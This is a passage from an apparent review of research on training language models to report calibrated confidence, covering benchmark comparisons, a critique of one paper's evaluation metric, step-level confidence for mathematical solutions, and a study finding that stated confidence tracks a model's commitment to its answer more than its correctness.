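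| Model | Accuracy | Ranking | Brier loss | Loss from a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Binary reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Both trained confidences were much better than a constant report, and accuracy didn't fall. GPT-5's confidences were barely better than a constant report, although it hadn't been trained for this task.

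The paper's headline comparison makes the small model look better than that. It gives the small model a "signal-to-noise gain" of 0.806 and GPT-5 a gain of 0.207. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, this measure is the logarithm of the average confidence in right answers divided by the average confidence in wrong ones. Dividing every reported confidence by ten wouldn't change it, so it doesn't reward honest probabilities. It also leaves out the model's overall accuracy. Averaged over all thresholds, GPT-5 still gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.4 for the small model.

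Wu and colleagues tested whether the skill carries over to other subjects by giving the mathematics-trained models factual questions from SimpleQA. The model that states its confidence got only 5.8% right. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45, and the researchers present this as evidence that the skill transfers. But an error of 0.46 is very large. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the model would still have answered at least 40% of the questions incorrectly.

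The critic did worse there, with a calibration error of 0.67, although it was the best calibrated on BeyondAIME. Damani and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a probe, which had a calibration error of 0.10 on HotPotQA and 0.38 on the other tests. Confidence read from a model's internals may therefore transfer less well than confidence the model is trained to output, which is a reason for caution about Che and colleagues' probe results.

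### Longer answers

A single confidence number is less useful for a long answer, which may be right in some places and wrong in others. Wu and colleagues had their model write its solution in separate steps and give a confidence for each, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful steps.

Training graded only the final answer, not individual steps, so the step confidences had to be combined into one number. Multiplying them assumes that errors are independent. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be a reasonable figure for a wrong solution even though 80% is far too high for its faulty steps. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model can report 11% overall only by giving 11% to at least one step, so training encourages it to identify the weakest step.

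GPT-5 then judged the steps. Using the lowest confidence raised the ranking measure from 0.62 for the untrained model to 0.79, while multiplying the confidences raised it to 0.74. But the Brier loss was 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.249 from always reporting 54%, the share of steps that were right. The model's confidence reports could help a user find the more doubtful steps, but the percentages couldn't be taken literally. These were also mathematical solutions with a final answer to check, whereas an essay or a piece of medical advice often has no such answer to train on.

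### What stated confidence measures

A confidence threshold helps only if the reported confidence reflects the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether it does in existing models. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, with no indication that another step would follow. It then received its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

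Four models that don't reason before answering each took two sets of questions, giving eight combinations. Confidence on a labelled scale was poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones, scoring 0.53 to 0.65 on the same ranking measure. It scored 0.05 to 0.26 higher at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer. The probability the model had assigned to its chosen option was a better guide to correctness, scoring 0.62 to 0.80, and in most combinations it predicted the later decision about equally well.

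A model could produce this gap just by applying a threshold to its confidence. If it stands by every answer it has rated above 60%, its confidence will predict that decision perfectly, however well or badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely helped tell right answers from wrong ones. In one model, Gemma 4, artificially shifting the internal activity associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

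The models in this study weren't trained with a reward that compares their stated confidence with the truth. Such training seems to help. On HotPotQA, the ranking measure rose from 0.54 in the untrained model to 0.69 in the one Damani and colleagues trained with the Brier loss. That is still far from perfect, and where the reported confidence doesn't track correctness, it might still track the model's readiness to stand by its answer. If so, a user who raised the threshold would partly be selecting the answers the model was most ready to defend. Repeating the two-stage test on a model trained this way would show how much of the problem remains.
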